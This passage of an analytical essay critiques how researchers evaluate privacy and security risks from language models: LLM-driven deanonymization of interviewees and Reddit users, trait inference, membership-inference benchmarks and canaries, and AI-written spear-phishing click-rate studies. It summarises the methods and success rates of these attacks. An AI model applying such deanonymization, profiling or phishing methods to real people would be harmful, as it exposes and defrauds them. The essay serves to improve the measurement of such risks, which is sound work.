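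A better check would be to ask the people concerned, but that means telling them that a stranger has identified them. Li reported the matches to Anthropic instead. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anyone who followed that advice is less likely to be among the matches. But the interview script for the general workforce also promised that nothing would be "personally attributed to you", so many people may have seen no need to be careful.

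### Invented interviews with real people

Wen and Li dealt with the missing labels by generating new interviews about people they could name. They took 822 people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and answer questions, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked. An LLM then turned each person's facts into a fictional interview about AI at work, without names. Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people.

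That is about fourteen times the 3.4% from the real interviews. The two figures come from different models and different rules for counting a success, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gap is due to selection, but selection probably explains much of it. People who invite questions from strangers on Reddit are often looking for publicity. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the sample. Three of the models could identify between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, presumably because those people appeared in the training data.

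The invented interviews may also reveal more identifying detail than real ones. Wen and Li instructed the LLM to include as many of the supplied facts as it could while keeping the conversation natural, and about half of them appeared in the interviews. Those facts came from public web pages, and the attacking models then searched the web. When 30 people tried to tell real interviews from invented ones, they were right 49% of the time, about chance. This is good evidence that the interviews sound real, but it doesn't show that they contain a realistic amount of identifying detail, which recall depends on. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as the risk to the general population.

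### Asking for volunteers

Researchers could instead ask pseudonymous users to share their real names in confidence, run the attack on their unaltered accounts, and check its guesses against those names. This would reliably test the attack on real writing that people had meant to be anonymous.

A whistleblower has strong reasons to refuse to take part in a deanonymization test. People with little to hide are more likely to agree and have probably taken fewer precautions, which would make measured recall too high. But some people would join because they are proud of how well they cover their tracks and want to test this, and they would lower recall. The wording of the invitation might determine which group is larger, since a gift card would attract people who don't mind being found, while those worried about being found would be drawn to a free privacy check.

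Volunteers who know about the test may also delete their most revealing posts. Researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of the public posts before they send the invitations.

Leaks provide labels without users' consent. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Ederer and others, who exploited a weakness in how an anonymous forum for economists generated usernames and recovered the IP addresses behind 66% of the posts. Such labels cover secretive users as well as careless ones. However, an IP address often points to a household or a university rather than one person, and a test that uses these labels relies on a breach of privacy.

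### Whether the rate of wrong guesses carries over

Lermen and colleagues respond to the complaint that their samples are too easy. They designed the attack to keep wrong guesses rare, so any guess it makes should be right "independent of the setting". On this view, the attack will abstain more often on people who reveal less, but its rate of wrong guesses will stay the same and the guesses it does make will remain trustworthy.

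Even if an attack makes wrong guesses at the same rate on more guarded users as on self-linked ones, its precision may be lower. Suppose that out of 1,000 self-linked users it names 450 correctly and 20 wrongly, for a precision of 450/470, or 96%. If it names 45 correctly and again 20 wrongly out of 1,000 more guarded users, its precision falls to 45/65, or 69%. For precision to stay at 96%, wrong guesses would also have to fall tenfold, from 20 to 2.

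Wen and Li's results were close to this. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and settings, their reported recall and precision imply about 51 correct and 6 wrong high-confidence guesses per 100 interviews with professors, and about 6 correct and 6 to 7 wrong per 100 interviews with actors. The number of wrong guesses per 100 interviews was nearly the same for both groups, as Lermen and colleagues would predict, but precision was 90% for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li think professors are easier to find because their publications and employers are indexed online, while large casts share the same film credits.

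The rate of wrong guesses may not be stable either. In its three tests in the table above, the agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the academics and 3% of the people asking for résumé advice. The two Reddit samples are so small (five wrong guesses and one) that chance could explain much of the difference, but these results don't show that the rate is fixed. For people who hide, the rate could be higher or lower, because an attack with less information might abstain more often or might name a more visible person who happens to fit.

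The same paper mentions a test by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus in which even the best LLMs struggled to identify people in anonymized court rulings, although LLMs had been good at identifying people from Wikipedia text. The people who were easiest to label were again the easiest to identify.

### When most people have no match

In all the tests in the table, each target had a correct answer to find. A real attacker may have no such luck. Someone who takes a company's staff list and looks for each employee on Hacker News will find that most of them have never posted there. Lermen and colleagues write π for the share of targets who have any match, and give precision as

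precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of people with a match for whom the attack picks the wrong one. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people without a match for whom the attack makes any guess, since every such guess is wrong. The formula divides correct guesses by all guesses.

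Take an attack with a TPR of 0.45, an FMR of 0.02 and an FPIR of 0.01, and let it loose on 10,000 targets.

| Share with a match (π) | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 200 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 450 | 110 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 101 | 31% |

The attack is equally good in every row. In the last row, nearly all the wrong guesses are about targets who have no match. Low recall reduces precision further. If only one target in ten has a match and recall is 4.5% instead of 45%, precision drops to 29%.

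Lermen and colleagues reply that an attacker can raise the threshold. They ran two versions of the attack on about 5,000 additional Reddit users, leaving the other half of each user's history out of the pool, and used the results to calculate precision for different values of π, the share of targets with a match. They report that with a strict enough threshold, the attack still has a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match.

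The test is too small to support this claim. Among 10 million targets, 1,000 would have a match, and the attack would name 90 of them correctly. Precision of 90% then allows only ten wrong guesses, or about one per million people without a match. A test on 5,000 such people can't measure a rate that low. One wrong guess among them would have implied about 2,000 among the 10 million, and a precision of 4%, so the attack must have made none at that threshold. But zero errors in 5,000 tries is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, which would mean 6,000 wrong guesses and a precision below 2%. Lermen and colleagues do note that their estimates vary a great deal when π is small.

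The reply is stronger when matches are only moderately rare. If one target in ten has a match, the same worst case gives a precision of about 94%, not counting wrong guesses about targets who do have a match. An attacker with a reasonably good list of targets could reliably identify some of them.

### Setting the threshold without labels

Researchers choose a threshold after seeing which guesses were right. An attacker can't see that and usually doesn't know π either. They could tune the attack on self-linked accounts, as the researchers did, but the threshold would then suit people who resemble self-linkers. A threshold that gives 90% precision on professors could give very low precision on actors.

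The attacker's best substitute for ground truth is the model's own reported confidence. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest combinations that could search the web, keeping only the guesses that the model rated high or very high raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. This filtering required no labels, and the result is the best evidence for Lermen and colleagues' position.

However, the ratings mean different things in different models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as high and 97% of the time when it rated it as very high. An attacker without labels would not know to discard the high-confidence guesses. When Wen and Li took web search away from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the precision of its very-high-confidence guesses fell from 99% to 55%. Because all 822 people had a correct answer, these tests can't show how confident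 the models would be about someone who has no web presence.

Some attackers don't need a good threshold. A stalker with a single target can look through ten candidates and rule out nine, and a scammer loses little by writing to the wrong person. But the people wrongly named may be seriously harmed. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases. Recall doesn't count these people, so an evaluation of harm should also report how many wrong names the attack produces.

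### People who hide

Deanonymization matters most for people who try not to be found, and self-linked accounts represent them worst. Edwards and colleagues built a tool for collecting self-linked profiles and warned that the data may not be valid for finding users who try to hide the connection between their accounts.

Wen and Li came close to simulating a person who tries to hide their identity. They took 143 invented interviews from which at least one model had identified the person, and altered them in several ways. On average, models identified the person in 75% of attempts on the originals. Masking named entities, such as places and organizations, reduced this only to 62%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, although it changed less than 1% of the text. After these replacements, every attack failed on 44 of the interviews.

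Lying about oneself therefore seems to help a good deal more than leaving out names. Several models still detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original guess. The false details also came from an LLM that had a list of the true facts and could search the text for each one. A real person would have to guess which details could identify them and keep their lies consistent for years. On the other hand, the 143 interviews concerned people with a public profile, whom a model can find from whatever true details remain. A private person who told the same lies might be much safer.

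Traditional authorship analysis identifies people by habits such as how often they use certain small words, and its practitioners try to keep the topic from influencing the result. The attack that Lermen and colleagues built works mainly from what people say about their city, job, hobbies and opinions, so someone who carefully disguises their writing style but still mentions the same small town and rare illness would gain little protection. The reverse case is more worrying for an evaluator, because someone who never reveals a personal fact but writes in a recognizable way would look safe in a test of this attack and could still be exposed by one that also used style. Lermen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

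To get ground truth on people who hide, researchers could ask volunteers to open new accounts, take part in a forum for a few months, and try to stay anonymous, and offer a prize to those the attack fails to identify. The researchers would know who owned each account, and the volunteers would not need to have disclosed anything beforehand. But the volunteers would still be beginners competing for a prize, and a dissident who has been hiding for ten years may be much better at staying anonymous.

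## Using self-declared traits and known training data as privacy labels

Researchers can also test whether a model can infer a trait such as politics, home city or illness from someone's posts, or whether an outsider can discover that a particular record was in a model's training data. Neither test requires a name, and the labels for both are easy to get, because many people state their politics in a profile and some developers publish their training data. Relying on easy labels introduces selection bias here too, but for traits, some researchers have also collected labels that were harder to get so they could measure that bias.

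### Politics, location and illness

By 2013, several papers had reported that software could tell Republican Twitter users from Democratic ones with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, examined how much this accuracy depended on which users were studied. They collected accounts from 397 politicians, whose party is a matter of record, and 1,837 people who declared a party or political leaning in their profiles. To get closer to ordinary users, they took 10,000 random US accounts with no such declaration and looked for tweets with hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. Paid workers read up to ten of these tweets per account, and an account stayed in the study only if at least three of five workers agreed on its party.

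A classifier trained and tested on politicians was right 91% of the time. The figure was 84% for the self-declared users and 68% for the more ordinary ones (65% in the paper's abstract). Guessing "Democrat" every time would have been right for about 60% of that last group. Accuracy probably dropped because politicians of the two parties differ more in what they write about than their ordinary supporters do. The topics typical of each party overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among ordinary users.

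The gap between self-declared users and everyone else is probably wider than these 16 points, because even the "ordinary" users were people whose politics a stranger could guess from ten tweets. Only about 3% of the 10,000 random accounts ended up in that group. The others had used none of the hashtags, or the workers could not agree on their politics.

For location, the gap had a simpler cause, which was how much people tweeted. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared people who attach GPS coordinates to their tweets with people who name a city in their profile. They took 2,500 users of each type from each of the ten largest US metropolitan areas and trained a classifier to guess the area from the text. The GPS users were easier to place overall because they tweeted more. Among users with similar numbers of tweets, the difference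 in accuracy was not significant. A researcher who knows how much people post could therefore correct for most of this bias.

The GPS group also included slightly more women and young people, whom the classifier located less accurately, so two biases partly canceled out. But everyone in both groups had disclosed a location, so the comparison can't show how accurate the classifier would be for people who keep theirs private. The result also depends on whether researchers sample users or tweets. Tsou and Zhang (2017), in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, found that 1% of active users produced 16% of the tweets with a location. Sampling tweets would give those users 16 times their share of the result.

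The largest gap comes from mental health research. Researchers who try to detect mental illness from posts need people with a known diagnosis, and they often use people who announce one online. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained four models to recognize people with schizophrenia, each with a different label. They then tested all four on the same 29 people, 20 with a clinical diagnosis and 9 healthy volunteers. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person with the label above a random person without it (0.5 for guessing).

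| Label used in training | People with the label | AUC on similar people | AUC on the 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support group on Twitter | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Says on Twitter that they have a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Says so, and clinicians find it genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on followers of a support group did best in its own test but worst on patients. Such followers include carers, charities and professionals, and the model had learned to treat phrases like "mental health" as signs of illness, so it misclassified a healthy volunteer who used such words in passing. The model trained on other patients did well, which shows that the patients were not especially hard to recognize. The other three models had learned to recognize the language of people who talk publicly about schizophrenia.

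With only 29 people, chance could easily move an AUC by 0.2, so 0.38 may be no worse than guessing. The patients' and healthy volunteers' posts also came almost entirely from Facebook, while the other three models were trained on Twitter posts. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar, but their measure was coarse, so some of the drop may be due to the change of site.

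### Language models and annotated profiles

An LLM can guess traits without training on labeled users, so it should be less prone to the mistake that Ernala and colleagues found. The problem that Cohen and Ruths found is harder to avoid, because ordinary users may reveal less about their traits. Evaluators also still need labels to test the LLM.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) read comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labeled eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, which took about 112 hours. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something personal. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of on its first guess, and 95.2% within three guesses.

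Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels. Staab and colleagues could assign 1,184 and were reasonably sure of 1,066, about a quarter of the total. GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy therefore covers only the traits that a careful reader could infer. If GPT-4 had been wrong about all the rest, its accuracy across all 4,160 would have been 22%. The true figure must be higher, since even blind guesses about someone's sex are right about half the time, but the study's data can't narrow it much further.

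Most of the labels were also easy. The annotators rated 872 of the 1,184 at level 1 or 2 on a five-level difficulty scale. On the five traits for which the paper reports accuracy by difficulty, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% at level 1 to 69% at level 5, with a rebound to 84% at level 4. The overall decline is small, but level 5 had at most 20 labels for those traits. The scale also goes only as far as what the annotators could work out with a search engine, and it has no level for people who reveal nothing a human would notice.

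A test that uses these labels measures whether the model agrees with a human reader, which is not quite the same as whether it is right about the user. A user who pretends to be 25 would fool both the annotator and the model, and the test would count the model's answer as correct.

Most research on profiling with LLMs still targets a fixed list of traits, such as age and location, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). Newer attacks automate more of the process. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a team of LLM agents collect a user's posts and record anything personal, including health conditions and relationships. On 250 Reddit users, the system produced an average of 86 facts per person. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these facts against the posts. They accepted every one the system had rated 4 or 5 out of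 5 for confidence, and 98% of its output had such a rating.

This test measures precision but not recall, because nobody counted the facts that the system missed. It also overrepresents talkative people. The Reddit users had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and someone who reveals 200 facts counts twenty times as much in the sample as someone who reveals ten. If the system learned nothing about a user, that user wouldn't affect the accuracy.

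To get more reliable labels for comparing versions of their system, Du and colleagues used 220 Twitter accounts belonging to verified figures and people with public profiles, whose details they could look up elsewhere. This avoids annotator mistakes but brings back the selection bias of self-linked accounts, since these people have chosen to be public.

They also used SynthPAI, a set of 300 invented profiles. Researchers can share this data freely because it puts no real person at risk. But as with Wen and Li's invented interviews, the designers decide how much each person reveals. The invented users had about 26 comments each, far fewer than the real Reddit users, so the two sets could easily differ in how much they reveal.

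Staab and colleagues tested simulated people who were trying to keep their traits private. GPT-4 played 20 characters under instructions not to reveal their age, sex or location, while a second copy of GPT-4, the attacker, chatted with them and tried to find out. Over 224 conversations, the attacker's first guess was right 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time for sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Staab and colleagues note that testing this on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns. But the result depends on how well GPT-4 imitates a guarded person, and a model told to hide its city may drop hints that a person with a real reason to hide would not.

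Current models have probably narrowed the older gap between easily labeled people and everyone else, but are unlikely to have closed it. Better models can use fainter clues, such as a local name for a traffic maneuver, and don't rely on the slogans that set politicians apart, but they can't recover what a person never wrote. The 2026 models that Wen and Li tested were still far more precise about professors than about actors. Using a current model to repeat the comparison between politicians, self-declared partisans and ordinary users would provide better evidence than another high score on annotated profiles.

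### Whether a record was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular record. If a clinic trained a model on its psychiatric patients' notes, finding that someone's note was in the training data would reveal that they had been a patient. The standard test mixes training records (members) with other records (non-members) and measures how well the attack separates them. An attack that gets no information from the model should do no better than random guessing.

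That is true only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If every training document began with the same stock phrase and no other document did, an attack could separate the two groups almost perfectly without using the model.

Many real test sets have a milder version of this flaw. Most developers of large models don't release a random sample of documents held back from training, so researchers have often collected non-members afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. A page that mentions the summer of 2023 can therefore be identified as a non-member from its text alone, without testing what the model has memorized.

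In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks, which guess whether a text was in a model's training data (a "member") without looking at the model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Checking whether the latest date in each text was before 2023 identified 52.3% at the same error rate, and a classifier that only counts words identified 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight test sets in the paper, though on some only narrowly.

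Careful matching did not remove the problem. One dataset used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. Another dataset matched image captions so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues could still pick out unusual captions, partly from stray Russian letters. With 1% of non-members wrongly flagged, they identified 8.9% of members, while the best attack that used the model identified 2.5%.

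These results show that we can't tell from these test sets whether the published attacks work, because an attack could get its whole score by recognizing old text.

### Clean comparisons

A fair test needs non-members that differ from members only by chance. Das and colleagues recommended testing on models whose developers had set aside a random part of the data. Even a random split can go wrong if the data contain near-copies of the same text. Some researchers removed every non-member that overlapped heavily with the training data, but this left unusually original non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which, after such filtering, a word-counting classifier separated members from non-members with an AUC of up to 0.86 without using the model.

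Their own solution relies on the order of training. Some developers shuffle the training data, publish the order, and save copies of the model during training. For a copy saved partway through, the documents already used are members and those still to come are non-members, so the shuffle alone determines which group a document falls in. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on this comparison, as they should. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored in the same range, and none did significantly better than chance.

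Given their sample size, Wang and colleagues could have missed an AUC of about 0.52. They also note that the attacks may work on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for poor results like these. A model trained about once on each document in a huge dataset may retain little of each one, and the text of members and non-members overlaps so much that membership becomes vague. This overlap seriously complicates privacy evaluation. If a woman's address appears in one training document and one non-member document, an attack that flags both has correctly detected that the model was trained on her address, but the test counts the second flag as an error.

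The attacks may also have been too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used an attack that trains 128 extra models on random halves of the data to learn how a model behaves with and without each record. It clearly beat chance, but under ordinary training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models of up to a billion parameters. This attack needs far more compute than most attackers have. Tests usually rely on attacks that need less, and finding no leakage with those doesn't show that a model leaks nothing.

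### The most exposed records

All of these scores are averages over records, and an average can look safe when one person has no privacy at all. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make the point with a system they call "name and shame". It announces whether one particular record was in the training data and reveals nothing about any other. For a test on N records, the attack's recall (the share of members it identifies) and its false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) satisfy

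recall ≤ false positive rate + 1/N

With 50,000 records, the last term is 0.002 percentage points, so the system would pass almost any test based on averages. Adding more harmless records would make it look even safer, though nothing would change for the person it exposes.

Ordinary models have a less extreme version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues tested an attack on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures. Across the whole collection, the attack identified 4% of the pictures used in training while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those that weren't. For the most exposed picture, it succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate. The most exposed pictures were odd, such as a boat on land or a person labeled "truck".

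Exposure is uneven in language models too. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts seen late in training were more exposed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average difference between the scores of members and non-members, and finds most of the remaining difference in the top tenth. So a minority of training records stands out much more than the average difference would imply.

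Finding the most exposed record directly is impractical because it requires training a great many models with and without each record. Aerni and colleagues trained on 20,000 random splits of the data to do this. Planting canaries, which are test records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones, takes far fewer models. Aerni and colleagues made canaries by giving 500 pictures random wrong labels, then trained only 64 models, including each canary in the training data for a random half of them. The attack did about as well on these canaries as on the most exposed real picture. It would have averaged only 63% on the 500 most exposed real pictures, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

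Canaries solve the labeling problem because researchers decide at random which ones go into the training data. The researchers therefore know which canaries are members, and members can't differ systematically from non-members in date or style. Aerni and colleagues used canaries, along with attacks adapted to each defense, to test five methods for protecting training data. They found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had.

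Designing a canary takes judgment. Five hundred pictures of boats on land would be poor canaries, because the model would learn that boats are often on land and no single picture would stand out. Mislabeled examples would not work as canaries if the training method ignores labels. Aerni and colleagues describe choosing strong canaries for a given defense as an open problem, so a low score may mean only that the researchers chose weak canaries.

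### What canaries leave out

A canary test can't measure how many real people are as exposed as the canary. If an attack detects the canaries 99% of the time, the training data might contain ten people with equally exposed records or ten thousand. The average over real records puts an upper limit on how many very exposed records there can be. An evaluator estimating total harm needs both the canary result and this average.

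Canaries also have no owners, so they can't be used to measure how much exposure would harm people. The most unusual record in a dataset could be a note about a rare disease or a badly scanned menu. An alarming canary result would mean little harm to people if the records that models memorize best are mostly menus, but if they are mostly medical notes, the harm could be far greater than an estimate based on the average.

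A record that is vulnerable to one attack may not be vulnerable to another. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were, and estimated how hard they would be to extract from the model. Even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Someone whose record is in that group might have reason to fear an attacker who already has the record and wants to confirm that the model was trained on it, but not one who wants to extract it.

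Finally, researchers usually plant a canary only once, while a real person may appear in many records. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Someone whose address appears on forty web pages could be more exposed than any canary planted once, even if each page is unremarkable.

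## Recruiting recipients for phishing tests

A web server records who opens the link in a phishing test, so researchers can score the test without knowing anything private about the recipients. They still have to decide whom to contact and how much to tell them beforehand. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Recipients | What they know beforehand | Who is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
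| Volunteers with a cover story | They are in a study, but not that it concerns phishing | People who ignore study invitations |
| Volunteers who judge emails | Some of the emails are phishing | The same people, and often anyone who fails an attention check |
| Employees, without individual consent | Usually nothing about the particular test | Retired, unemployed and self-employed people |
| Members of the public, under a waiver of consent | Nothing | People whose addresses the researchers can't get |

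Asking for consent affects both who takes part and how they behave. Testing people without asking avoids those effects but is harder to justify.

### Volunteers who expected marketing emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested personalized phishing on 101 people. They recruited participants with flyers on and around university campuses and through university email lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, the volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers said they would use this information to send targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or say they would record clicks.

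The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam email advertising a $320 research workshop, adapted until it passed spam filters. Another group all got the same email, written by human experts, offering research assistant positions. For the AI group, a tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, write a personalized email. The last group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

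| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts here are worked out from the percentages in the paper. The intervals account only for chance, so they apply only to similar volunteers. Even among such volunteers, the click-through rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about a third to more than two thirds.

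The AI emails clearly beat the control email, by 42 percentage points (interval roughly 17 to 61). The claim that they performed "on par with human experts" has weaker support, because the groups were so small that the AI emails could really be about 25 points better or worse than the experts' emails.

The control email was also easy to outperform. It asked people to pay for something, while the expert email offered them a position. The control email printed in the paper advertised an eight-week workshop starting on February 1, 2024, but the expert and AI examples have deadlines in November 2024. If the researchers sent all the emails in the same period, the workshop had ended months earlier. A comparison with one unattractive email can't show how much AI adds to phishing in general.

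The expert group was so small that a formatting mistake may have noticeably affected its click rate. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the published click rate of 54% combines both versions.

The sign-up form also made the attack easier. Heiding and colleagues gave the tool each person's affiliation and field, which they say helped it find the right person even when the name was common. It found accurate and useful information for 88% of the people it searched for. Students and researchers also tend to have public pages that list their projects. A criminal with only a list of email addresses would lack the sign-up details, and may find nothing about someone with little public information online,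 such as a retired bus driver. About 40% of the survey answers from the two AI groups named personalization as a reason for trusting the email, so the method probably works best on the kind of people the study recruited.

Some of the 101 volunteers may never have seen their phishing email. Only 60 clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others don't check their email regularly, in which case the true click rates would be higher. Dividing the 44 clicks across all four groups by those 60 people gives 73%, but that may be too high, because none of the 41 people left out clicked, and some of them may have read the email and recognized the scam. If everyone who claimed a reward had also seen their phishing email, the click rate among people who saw one was between 44% (if all 101 saw it) and 73% (if only those 60 did).

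### How 54% became a general figure

A year later, the 54% was circulating as a fact about phishing in general. Microsoft (2025) credits the study in an endnote to its annual Digital Defense Report. The note gives the paper's title, lists its authors as "Harvard Kennedy School et al." and mentions only the finding that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It doesn't mention the 101 volunteers or how the researchers found them.

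A Microsoft summary reports a 54% click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails" and 12% for "standard attempts", without naming a study beside the numbers. The figure next to them comes from 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader could easily assume that Microsoft measured the click rates on a similar scale.

News coverage repeated the comparison without saying where it came from. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the sentence from Microsoft's report and presents it as a fact about users. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, which relies on another outlet's story, also says that AI emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients. The control group had only three clicks, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14 even among university volunteers.

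*Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable*, a post by the email company Paubox, goes further by saying that Microsoft's report "measured" the 54% and found 12% for emails "written manually". That contradicts one of the study's main results, that emails written by human experts also got 54%. The 12% came from a single adapted spam message.

At each step, the writers repeated the numbers without describing the participants. An accurate version would take only one more line: "Among 101 university volunteers who expected marketing emails, 54% clicked on a personalized AI email and 12% on an adapted spam email." The 101 includes two groups that these percentages don't cover, but readers would at least know not to apply the percentages to the whole public.

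### Older volunteers

Per email, university volunteers clicked about twelve times as often as the 108 older volunteers in Heiding and Lermen's study (54% versus 4.5%). Of the 268 emails sent to the older volunteers, 12 succeeded. The study's 11% click rate for this group is per person, and each person got up to three emails, so comparing it with 54% understates the gap as about fivefold.

The university volunteers and the seniors got different kinds of emails, so the results don't show that older people are harder to fool. The volunteers got offers related to their work, and many of the emails drew on a personal profile. One of the emails to the seniors offered free coffee at a charity event and needed only a first name to fill in the template. The AI models also differed. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails and accounted for eight of the 12 successes, while the 73 emails from DeepSeek and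 GPT models got no clicks.

Consent may also have pushed the two results in opposite directions. Heiding and Lermen suspect it lowered their result, since volunteers who also got several emails within a few days may have been on their guard. In the university study, consent could have raised the click rate. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted emails based on their field, so a stranger's message about their research was roughly what they expected. Without that agreement, a stranger who knew so much about them might have seemed suspicious. Some may also have thought that opening the link was part of the paid task.

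If the cover story did make personalized mail seem normal, it probably helped the AI emails more than the workshop advertisement, which addressed its reader as "Dear Researcher". That would have inflated both the rates and the difference between them. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because a cover story that everyone hears can still make some emails more believable than others.

This is only a hypothesis, and the opposite is possible, since people who expect marketing often ignore it. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of the volunteers to expect targeted marketing and the other half only that the study is about how people use email, then sending both groups the same mix of emails. If the advantage of the AI emails were smaller in the second group, the cover story would have contributed to it. Researchers could also wait several months between sign-up and the first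 email, to give people time to forget about the study.

The choice of volunteers also affects estimates of how profitable AI phishing is. Heiding and colleagues calculated a phisher's hourly profit as

profit per hour = (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost per email) / hours per email − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The analysis lacked data on this for phishing, so it used a figure of 2.35% from ordinary marketing. With a payoff of $136, a cost of five cents and one minute of work per email, a click rate of 53.8% gives a profit of about $66 an hour after subtracting the average US wage. At the seniors' click rate of 4.5%, this becomes a loss of about $29 an hour. For a phisher whose alternative is the average Russian wage, the same change in click rate reduces the profit from about $95 an hour to almost nothing.

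Neither the 4.5% nor the 54% is a general click rate, and the seniors' emails were less personal. But the calculation shows that the economic conclusion depends heavily on who signed up. Heiding and colleagues also assume that the chance of success is unrelated to how much money a victim can lose. If the people who are easiest to fool also have the most money to lose, as in the earlier two-group example, phishing would be more profitable than estimated.

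One of the seniors who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers that he had recently been caught in a real phishing scam and lost nothing only because his bank refused to make the payment. So a consenting sample can include people at high risk. But a single interview can't show how many such people the sample included, or whether the study missed people like him whose banks made the payment.

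### People who know that they are judging phishing

Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by showing people emails and asking which ones are phishing, but this puts them on guard. In the role-play experiment *Phishing for the Truth*, described earlier, people who knew the study's purpose handled phishing emails better than those who didn't. A judging task therefore probably understates how often people fall for phishing in daily life.

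Playing a role could have the opposite effect, because someone who sorts an imaginary office worker's mail has no money or password of their own to lose and may take less care than they would at home. The comparison in *Phishing for the Truth* can't show how large this effect is because both groups were playing a role. To measure it, researchers would need a third group that handled its own mail.

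The proportion of phishing emails in a test can also affect the results. In 2021, Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, showed people 14 screenshots of emails, seven of them phishing. They told participants that the set included phishing emails but not how many. Few real inboxes contain such a high proportion, and people who see one scam after another will probably start to suspect the other emails.

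One advantage of judging tasks over click tests is that they measure false alarms. Suppose two people each label six of seven phishing emails as phishing, but one also mislabels one of seven genuine emails and the other mislabels five. A test that recorded only their responses to phishing would score them equally, even though the second person suspects most messages and would have trouble using email. A click test also can't distinguish people who recognized the phishing email from people who never opened it.

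#### Screening out careless people

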